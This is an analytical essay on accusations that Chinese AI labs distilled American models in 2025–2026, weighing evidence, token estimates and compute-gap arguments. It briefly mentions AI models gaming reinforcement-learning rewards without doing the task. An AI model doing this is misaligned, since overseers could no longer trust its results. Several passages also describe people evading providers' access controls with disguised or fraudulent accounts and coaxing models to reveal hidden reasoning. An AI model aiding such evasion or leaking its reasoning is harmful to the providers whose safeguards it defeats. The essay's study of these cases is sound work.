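All of this assumes DeepSeek described its training honestly. It published R1-Zero's weights, so anyone can check the scores, but the weights don't show what data the model was trained on.

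### OpenAI's letter to Congress

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, in a memo to the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China quoted by Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters. Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times adds that DeepSeek was using the results to train R1's successor.

OpenAI based the accusation on activity it observed on its own platform. Its internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had hidden their origin to get around its restrictions. It also claimed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically. OpenAI declined to comment on the memo, and DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Bloomberg.

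If OpenAI is right about the accounts, the memo is much stronger evidence of unauthorised access than anything from January 2025, because people who hide where they are connecting from presumably know that the provider would refuse them. It is harder to check whether that access was used for training. Bloomberg's account of the memo gives no number of accounts, requests or tokens, whereas Anthropic published its own counts that month.

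Software companies normally use code to collect a model's answers, so doing this isn't suspicious in itself. A developer may also query a rival's model to compare it with its own. Arena-Hard, one of the tests in DeepSeek's paper, uses a version of GPT-4 to judge answers, so DeepSeek had an ordinary reason to send OpenAI's models many requests. The content of the requests, which OpenAI can see but the public can't, could show whether they were for testing or training. A benchmark repeats a fixed set of questions, while someone building a training set wants as many different ones as possible.

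Reuters described distillation as an established model evaluating a newer model's answers. That would correspond to the judging stage of R1's training, or to grading a student model's own attempts, and it can improve a model without any copied answers in its training data. A developer could therefore use OpenAI's models as judges and truthfully deny having trained on OpenAI's reasoning examples. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek did this.

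OpenAI also warned in its memo that safeguards tend to disappear when a developer copies a model's abilities, which could make misuse in biology or chemistry easier. This is a general risk of copying, and is not evidence of how much DeepSeek had copied.

### The White House memo and Beijing's denial

In April 2026, the White House extended the accusation from one company to a whole industry. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, blamed entities "principally based in China" for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as quoted by Lawfare. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that these campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

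The word "appear" matters here, since the Berkeley imitators of ChatGPT also looked better than they were.

China's foreign ministry called the charge "slander", according to 4o4-ai's summary of an Ars Technica report. But in private, when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. This account comes from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, and is based partly on what a US official said.

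The two replies are compatible. A government can reject the word "theft" without denying that its companies train on American models' outputs.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026 (date from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek and five other companies extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

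The agencies say DeepSeek had been running an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including R1. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but do not publish any of the requests, account records or training data behind this list.

DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, so neither could have learned from a model created after its release. The table lists the ten models that can be identified with certainty, along with the first version of V3 or R1 released after each.

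| American model in the advisory | Release | Next V3 or R1 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | updated V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | updated R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | updated R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
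| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not the names of any OpenAI models. The closest names are GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025. At most three of the 12 models therefore existed when R1 first appeared.

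The agencies may be using "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models, including updates, which would make most of the list possible. FDD mentions separate claims that the updated R1 had learned from Gemini, which would fit the two Gemini previews. But DeepSeek released its last R1 in May 2025, so no released R1 can have learned from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 also came out after "mid-2025". Either the dates in the advisory are wrong or the list includes models that DeepSeek used later, for something else.

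The mistake means that most of the list has no bearing on the original R1, the model that started the dispute. The agencies could still be right about the campaign, since they may have seen records that they can't publish.

Among the models the agencies list for DeepSeek, those that predate R1 would have been poor sources of mathematical training data. GPT-4o scored lower on AIME 2024 than DeepSeek-V3-Base did before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 would have been a far better source, because it came out before R1 and reasoned at about the same level. But the agencies do not list it for DeepSeek, and OpenAI hid its reasoning traces.

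The skills the agencies say DeepSeek copied also fit R1's conversational training better than its reasoning. They include legal work, question answering, coaching, creative writing and tool use. The agencies don't list mathematics for DeepSeek, though they do for Moonshot, another Chinese developer. In their summary, however, the agencies say that DeepSeek targeted "reasoning capabilities".

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

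The agencies say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. The figure covers only V3's final training run, about 2.8 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour. When DeepSeek published the figure, it said that earlier research and experiments were not included.

But buying a teacher's outputs would have added little to the $5.6 million cost. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens for GPT-4o's output in late 2024. At that price, 4.3 billion tokens, the size of R1's entire set of fine-tuning examples, would have cost $43,000, less than 1% of the $5.6 million.

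The agencies may mean the large cost of developing the teacher model, but OpenAI paid that. DeepSeek would have paid the same price for GPT-4o as any other customer.

### How important was imitation to DeepSeek?

The agencies' boldest claim is that, for the six companies as a group, distillation is the "critical core" of development, not a supplement to it. They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as their reason.

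This reasoning is flawed because a company might go to great lengths to collect a rival's answers and still get most of its progress from elsewhere. To measure how much imitation contributed, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the copied data. No one has published such a comparison for V3 or R1.

DeepSeek trained V3-Base, R1's base model, on 14.8 trillion tokens. If it had extracted as many as 10 billion tokens from American models, they would amount to less than 0.1% of that data, but more than twice as much text as R1's fine-tuning examples contained. By this rough comparison, imitation on the scale that the agencies describe could have supplied most of R1's fine-tuning data but almost none of its base model's training data.

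Toner was more careful in her Senate testimony of April 2026. She sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and thinks this helps them. But she told the senators that public information does not make clear how much it helps, and that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She considers several other factors at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese researchers.

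Other explanations include direct theft and access to hardware. Toner lists a 2023 breach in which an attacker obtained details of OpenAI's methods from its internal messages, and a Google employee convicted of taking information about Google's AI chips. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank report critical of China, adds smuggled chips and remote access to foreign ones. DeepSeek also had legitimate help from Nvidia, whose engineers gave it technical support that improved R1, according to records the House committee obtained.

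The public evidence supports Toner's view better than the agencies' view. R1-Zero's results are direct evidence against the idea that imitation was the core of R1's reasoning, and the agencies offer no comparable evidence for it. However, Toner spoke five months before the advisory, and the agencies have access to intelligence that she doesn't. She also used to sit on OpenAI's board, though her testimony hardly favours the company's case.

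Stopping distillation would largely stop DeepSeek's progress if the agencies were right, but would only slow it somewhat if Toner is right. In that case, strict enough measures could hurt American companies more than they help them. Toner warns that attempts to detect distillation will also flag legitimate customers, because heavy commercial use of a model can look much like distillation.

### The accusations since the advisory

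On 30 September 2026, OpenAI made its next public accusation, that Moonshot had carried out large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). This time OpenAI published numbers, which Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports. The activity began on 1 July and jumped on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users made 16,000 requests. OpenAI then found related activity among over 15,000 users and said it had stopped all of it by 28 July.

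OpenAI linked a core part of this campaign to individuals associated with Moonshot and claimed that they had got its models to reveal hidden reasoning. Sixteen thousand reasoning traces would be useful, since two of the 32-billion-weight students described earlier did much better on AIME after learning from about 17,000 each. But OpenAI gives the number of requests, not the number of usable traces, and outsiders can't verify who sent them.

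DeepSeek came under suspicion again four weeks later, when The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* identifies the DeepSeek model involved as V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgrade released on 17 October. The report cites unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, and none of the three companies immediately commented. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that no public technical evidence confirms the accusation.

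The timing is at least plausible. OpenAI had released Astra in early September, which left DeepSeek about six weeks. That is enough time to fine-tune an existing model on new examples but hardly enough to train a large base model from scratch, so if DeepSeek used Astra's outputs, it probably used them to improve a model it had already built. The improvement from the previous V4.1-Flash to the new one would then be an upper limit on what Astra's outputs contributed, since DeepSeek may have made other changes too.

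The dispute had by then become part of a wider conflict over trade and security. On 19 October, the Department of Homeland Security banned US civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and ordered them to remove any already in use. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the US of politicising technology and trade. In these complaints, neither ministry addressed what DeepSeek had trained on.

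The best independent evidence so far comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which The Straits Times published in November. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, and companies building software to automate the process. This evidence does not depend on American companies' private records, and it shows that training on American models' outputs is common in China. But the documents mostly concern smaller models for particular uses, so they provide little evidence of how DeepSeek built R1.

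## Claude's outputs and the Chinese laboratories in 2026

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published much more than OpenAI about how Chinese firms use its models. Toner called Anthropic's February 2026 report the most detailed from the three leading American developers. Because Anthropic counts the exchanges for each firm, readers can estimate how much training data each could have collected.

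### Anthropic's disclosures

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June to two senators. Freifeld (2026) reported the second accusation for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

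| Firm | Exchanges with Claude | What the firm wanted from Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, understanding of images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

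Alibaba's exchanges took place over 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts. In the letter, which Quartz (2026) quotes, Anthropic called this "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date".

Anthropic says it identified the three firms in its February report using internet addresses, the technical data attached to their requests, and in some cases information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while the firm was still collecting outputs, and the timing fitted MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

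The counts are less certain than the identifications. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the firms bought access from resellers who spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests that collected training data with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic had to separate the two, and its report gives no error rate for this.

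No outsider has verified the numbers. SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection against distillation, repeats them in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* but labels them as the provider's allegations. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. In a policy paper, it argues that acting against distillation and closing loopholes in export controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

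But Anthropic's new measures against distillation might also reduce its revenue by 5–7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company would be unlikely to accept such a loss if it didn't believe its own accusations.

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter. The Chinese government had called similar claims by American companies baseless, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

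Hindustan Times cites a September report in which Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, far more than it had counted earlier. That period probably includes Alibaba's 45 days, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

### How much training data this could be

In April 2026, Epoch AI suggested that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. It took the tokens per exchange from Nathan Lambert, who gave a range of 10,000 to 25,000 in Interconnects. The table multiplies Anthropic's exchange counts by both ends of that range. Its last column compares the lower estimate with the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train six small models on R1's outputs.

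| Firm | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Tokens at 25,000 per exchange | Lower estimate relative to R1's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion | 0.35 times |
| Moonshot | 34 billion | 85 billion | 8 times |
| MiniMax | 130 billion | 325 billion | 30 times |
| Alibaba | 288 billion | 720 billion | 67 times |

DeepSeek therefore collected less text from Claude than its own small models had learned from, even if each exchange was 25,000 tokens long. The other three firms may have collected far more. For comparison, Lambert cites Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, which was fine-tuned on about 20 billion tokens. He thinks a set ten times as large would be reasonable, and that MiniMax's data could have meaningfully improved a model's training after the base stage.

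The weakest assumption is the length of an exchange, particularly for coding. A coding model works in steps, such as reading a file, changing a line and running a test, and its software normally sends the whole conversation again at each step. If a task takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the requests average 10,500 tokens, of which only 1,000 are new. If Anthropic counted each request as an exchange, MiniMax's 130 billion tokens might contain only about 13 billion tokens of distinct text, which is still three times what R1's students used.

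The table is also based on the assumption that every exchange became training data. A firm would throw away some answers, and some requests have other uses. Anthropic says that distillers also use Claude to generate tasks for reinforcement learning. The student model is then trained on those tasks without copying Claude's solutions.

DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Even a grade only a few tokens long can help train a model. But Claude would have supplied relatively few judgements even if all 150,000 exchanges had been for grading. For R1, DeepSeek had used its own V3 model to compare pairs of answers at least 264,000 times.

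The quality of the training data matters as well as the quantity. The models distilled from R1 learned from full reasoning traces, including false starts and corrections. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. Claude may then have written reasoning that led straight to the answer, which would give a student model fewer examples of noticing a mistake and recovering from it.

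A small collection of traces can still greatly improve a model that hasn't learned to reason at length, as 1,000 traces did for s1. But DeepSeek already had R1, which could generate as many traces as the company wanted to pay for. Lambert expected the Claude data to make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next main model, V4, and suspected that a small team had collected it without most of the company knowing.

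The September figure may mean that some of the other firms have enough text to use in the later stages of training a base model, as well as for fine-tuning. If each of the 180 million messages is an exchange of 10,000 tokens, the five firms together collected 1.8 trillion tokens, an average of 360 billion each. If Anthropic counted a prompt and its answer as two messages, the amounts are half as large, but could still be enough for some firms.

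Buying the text would have been cheap compared with developing the teacher model. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so 130 billion tokens would have cost just under $2 million at full price. Input tokens cost less. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese firms also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

### What the data is worth in computing power

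Epoch AI asks whether distillation could let a developer keep up with a leader that has ten times as much computing power. This gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

Epoch's best guess is that distillation saves a follower several times the compute but falls short of a tenfold saving. It describes this as a weak guess, and the evidence behind it varies:

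- R1's students matched models that had used several times as much compute in their base training on GPQA, a science test, and hundreds of times or more on MATH, a mathematics test.
- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch treats this as an upper limit.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from. People still preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons.

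These results measure different things, since a model can need fewer training tokens without having fewer weights, and vice versa. The mini models are an optimistic guide to what an outsider could achieve, because OpenAI can give its students the teacher's full probabilities. Epoch says the same of R1's students, but DeepSeek's paper describes fine-tuning them on R1's written answers. The R1 students' results are therefore more relevant than Epoch suggests to a firm that can only buy text.

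*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises an argument by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, about the size of the US lead. The US has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which should put it about 13 months ahead. The measured lead is about six and a half months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

Converting this into a saving in compute requires a simple model. Let R be the ratio between the leader's and the follower's effective compute, and T the time in which the leader's effective compute doubles. The lead in months is then

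L = T × log₂ R

For R = 16, log₂ R is 4, so a lead of 13 months implies T = 3.25 months. At that T, a lead of 6.5 months corresponds to R = 4 rather than 16, so the follower performs as if it had four times its actual compute, which fits Epoch's "several-fold" saving.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because IFP's method credits distillation with the effects of anything else that has kept China close. If T were 2.5 months, the expected lead would be ten months and only 3.5 months would need explaining. Efficient engineering, published research and chips used abroad could each explain part of that.

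ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses nearly the same numbers but attributes the difference to more than distillation. It puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow the US closely. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers can adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training tasks at a lower price, or obtain secrets through spies. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft attributes more of the difference to distillation. According to Hindustan Times, he estimates that the gap could almost double without it.

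The American agencies go furthest and call distillation the core of these firms' strategy. SCSP also considers distillation a serious threat, but is more careful about attributing the firms' progress to it. It bases its case on Anthropic's counts and on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and warns that the index can't distinguish the firms' own progress from gains made by copying.

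SCSP's own chart makes the agencies' claim harder to defend. It shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinking from roughly 26 ECI points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widening to about nine by November 2025. According to the agencies, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all collecting American outputs in the second half of 2025. If this collection was the main cause of Chinese progress, the gap should have shrunk in that period, though new data may take several months to show up in a released model.

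### Imitation before reinforcement learning

Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argue that such estimates overstate how much imitation helps. Both think a teacher's text is useful mainly for starting a model's reasoning, and that the largest gains then come from reinforcement learning (RL).

Imitating a few solutions can give a model the first successes that RL needs. Millidge points out that a developer without a teacher can instead sample the model repeatedly and fine-tune it on the correct solutions. If the model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, it needs 20 attempts per correct solution on average, so the developer uses more computing power to get what a teacher might provide in one answer.

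Millidge thinks developers struggle more often with the later steps. They need a wide variety of practice tasks, reliable checks on the answers, and safeguards against models earning the reward without doing the task. A teacher's solutions don't provide any of these, though Claude can help write new tasks, and Anthropic says some firms used it for this.

He also compares Chinese developers' use of Claude with American companies' practice of paying human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has such experts too, and its developers could hire them, at a higher price, if they lost access to Claude. This argument is about what could replace distillation and doesn't measure how much distillation contributes now.

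The strongest evidence for both researchers is R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by RL alone. The change in how developers spend their computing power also supports them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training after the base stage made up about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would reach 55% by late 2026. Lambert concludes that distillation now explains less of a model's final performance, because fine-tuning on a teacher's text makes up a smaller part of the model's training.

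Hindustan Times draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same trend. American developers spend a growing share of their computing power on finding solutions by trial and error, so a follower who can copy those solutions avoids a growing share of the computation.

The models distilled from R1 support this second view for models that are far behind, since imitation closed much more of the gap in mathematics than RL did on the same base model. But a developer whose model is already close to the leader's has less to copy. It also has to train its model for tasks with many steps, where a copier's errors compound. Lambert therefore expects distillation to help most when a model enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems on which American models are well ahead.

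Lambert and Millidge know this work from experience, but strict rules against distillation would make it harder for them to develop models. Lambert uses other models' outputs to develop open models, and Millidge says that Zyphra distils too.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released a preview of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Six days after the release, Michael Kratsios of the White House claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of accessing American models.

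NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reported that Moonshot had not responded. According to Heffernan, China's embassy called the accusation entirely unfounded and said the same of a related claim that Moonshot had trained K3 on restricted American chips in Thailand. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation.

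The dates are the main difficulty. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) gives 1 July as Fable's release date, only 15 days before K3's. Moonshot may have had slightly longer. Freifeld reports that Anthropic disabled its newest Mythos and Fable models worldwide after the US government restricted them on 12 June, so some customers must have had access before then.

The fifteen days between the two releases would have been enough for Moonshot to collect the data. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have made 9.6 million exchanges in that time, or 96 billion tokens if each exchange averaged 10,000. A single day would have yielded 6.4 billion tokens, more than R1's student models were trained on.

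Moonshot would have had much more trouble using the data in time. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that after fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, a developer still has to filter and generate more data, correct the model's behaviour and run extensive RL. A final round of fine-tuning could fit into two weeks, but the base model and most of the RL could not have depended on Fable. Lambert concludes that Fable probably had no impact on K3, though it could help later models. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claims, without giving evidence, that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May.

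Moonshot planned to publish K3's full weights on 27 July, so it could have kept training the model after the preview. But K3 already had its high ranking by then.

There is better evidence that K3 learned from some version of Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3 could have picked up the name from the web, like the earlier models that called themselves ChatGPT. Lambert thinks Chinese models more likely get it from fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning. That still isn't evidence that K3 learned from Fable in particular, because Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges with older Claude models to Moonshot in February.

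In September, the three American agencies repeated that Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3, but gave no dates, number of requests or examples. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence, so its inclusion is weak evidence of unauthorised access.

The agencies may have records that settle the question. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably trained K3 partly on Claude's outputs, but Fable 5's outputs are very unlikely to be the reason K3 came so close to that model.

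### American developers and Chinese teachers

American developers also learn from Chinese models, as the OpenThoughts project did from QwQ-32B and s1 did from R1. The researchers did not need false accounts, because Alibaba and DeepSeek had made the models' weights public.

In late July 2026, Beijing accused American companies of copying Chinese models and threatened trade retaliation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026). Epoch mentions suggestions that even Anthropic may have trained on DeepSeek's outputs, but gives them little weight. One method behind such claims compares the words and phrases that models use unusually often. By this measure, DeepSeek's models came to resemble Google's Gemini more and OpenAI's models less. Two models could also share a style because their developers collected the same web pages, so similar style is poor evidence of how much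 one model learned from another.

Good open models make the origin of a skill harder to trace. If Moonshot trains on answers from a model that learned from Claude, K3 may inherit some of Claude's habits even if Moonshot never sends Anthropic a request. Blocking Chinese accounts would not stop this kind of copying.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the lag as the number of months since an American or closed model first reached the follower's current score. Most recent estimates are between four and seven months.

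| Measure | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, average since 2023 | best Chinese models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| ECI, average since January 2026 | best open-weight models | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Joint US–UK assessment, cyber tasks | Kimi K3 | about 6 months |

The ECI figures come from two analyses by Epoch AI and its comparison of open and closed models. NDTV reports the British estimate, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports the joint assessment. La Nouvelle Tribune wrote in August that, after the release of K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, the gap had fallen to a few weeks. This is much shorter than the joint assessment's estimate for K3, and the difference may partly reflect the choice of tests. Lambert thinks Chinese developers' greater focus on benchmarks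 makes their models look slightly closer to the frontier than they are.

K3 also shows how briefly a follower can appear to have caught up. SCSP gives it an ECI score of 158, five points below Fable 5. By mid-September, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which widened the gap to eight points. K3 had fallen to ninth in Artificial Analysis' ranking, according to The Korea Times, because four companies had released better models.

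One would expect a fairly steady lag if Chinese developers depended on imitation. Each American release would give them a better model to imitate, and they would need several months to collect its outputs, train on them and release a new model. If the American models stopped improving, the Chinese developers would catch up and then slow down.

But the same pattern can occur without any copying. In the formula for the lead, L depends on the ratio between the two sides' compute. If both double their compute every year, neither the ratio nor the lead changes. Epoch thinks this is probably why the gap has stayed about the same. A steady flow of published methods would have a similar effect, as would access to American chips through other countries. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also stresses Chinese developers' inventiveness and talent.

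A sudden change in access to American models would help distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it warns that this may not last. Anthropic and OpenAI have also acted to close a loophole, discovered in August, that exposed their models' hidden reasoning. If Khan is right, the lag should gradually grow towards a year or more.

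The result will take time to appear. Even if Chinese models stopped improving, the lag could grow by only one month per month, so it would not double from 6.5 months to 13 until spring 2027. If they continued to improve at half the American pace, the doubling would take 13 months. Chinese firms can also keep using the answers they have already collected and train on the outputs of open models. Any change in their chip supply during this time would also affect the lag.
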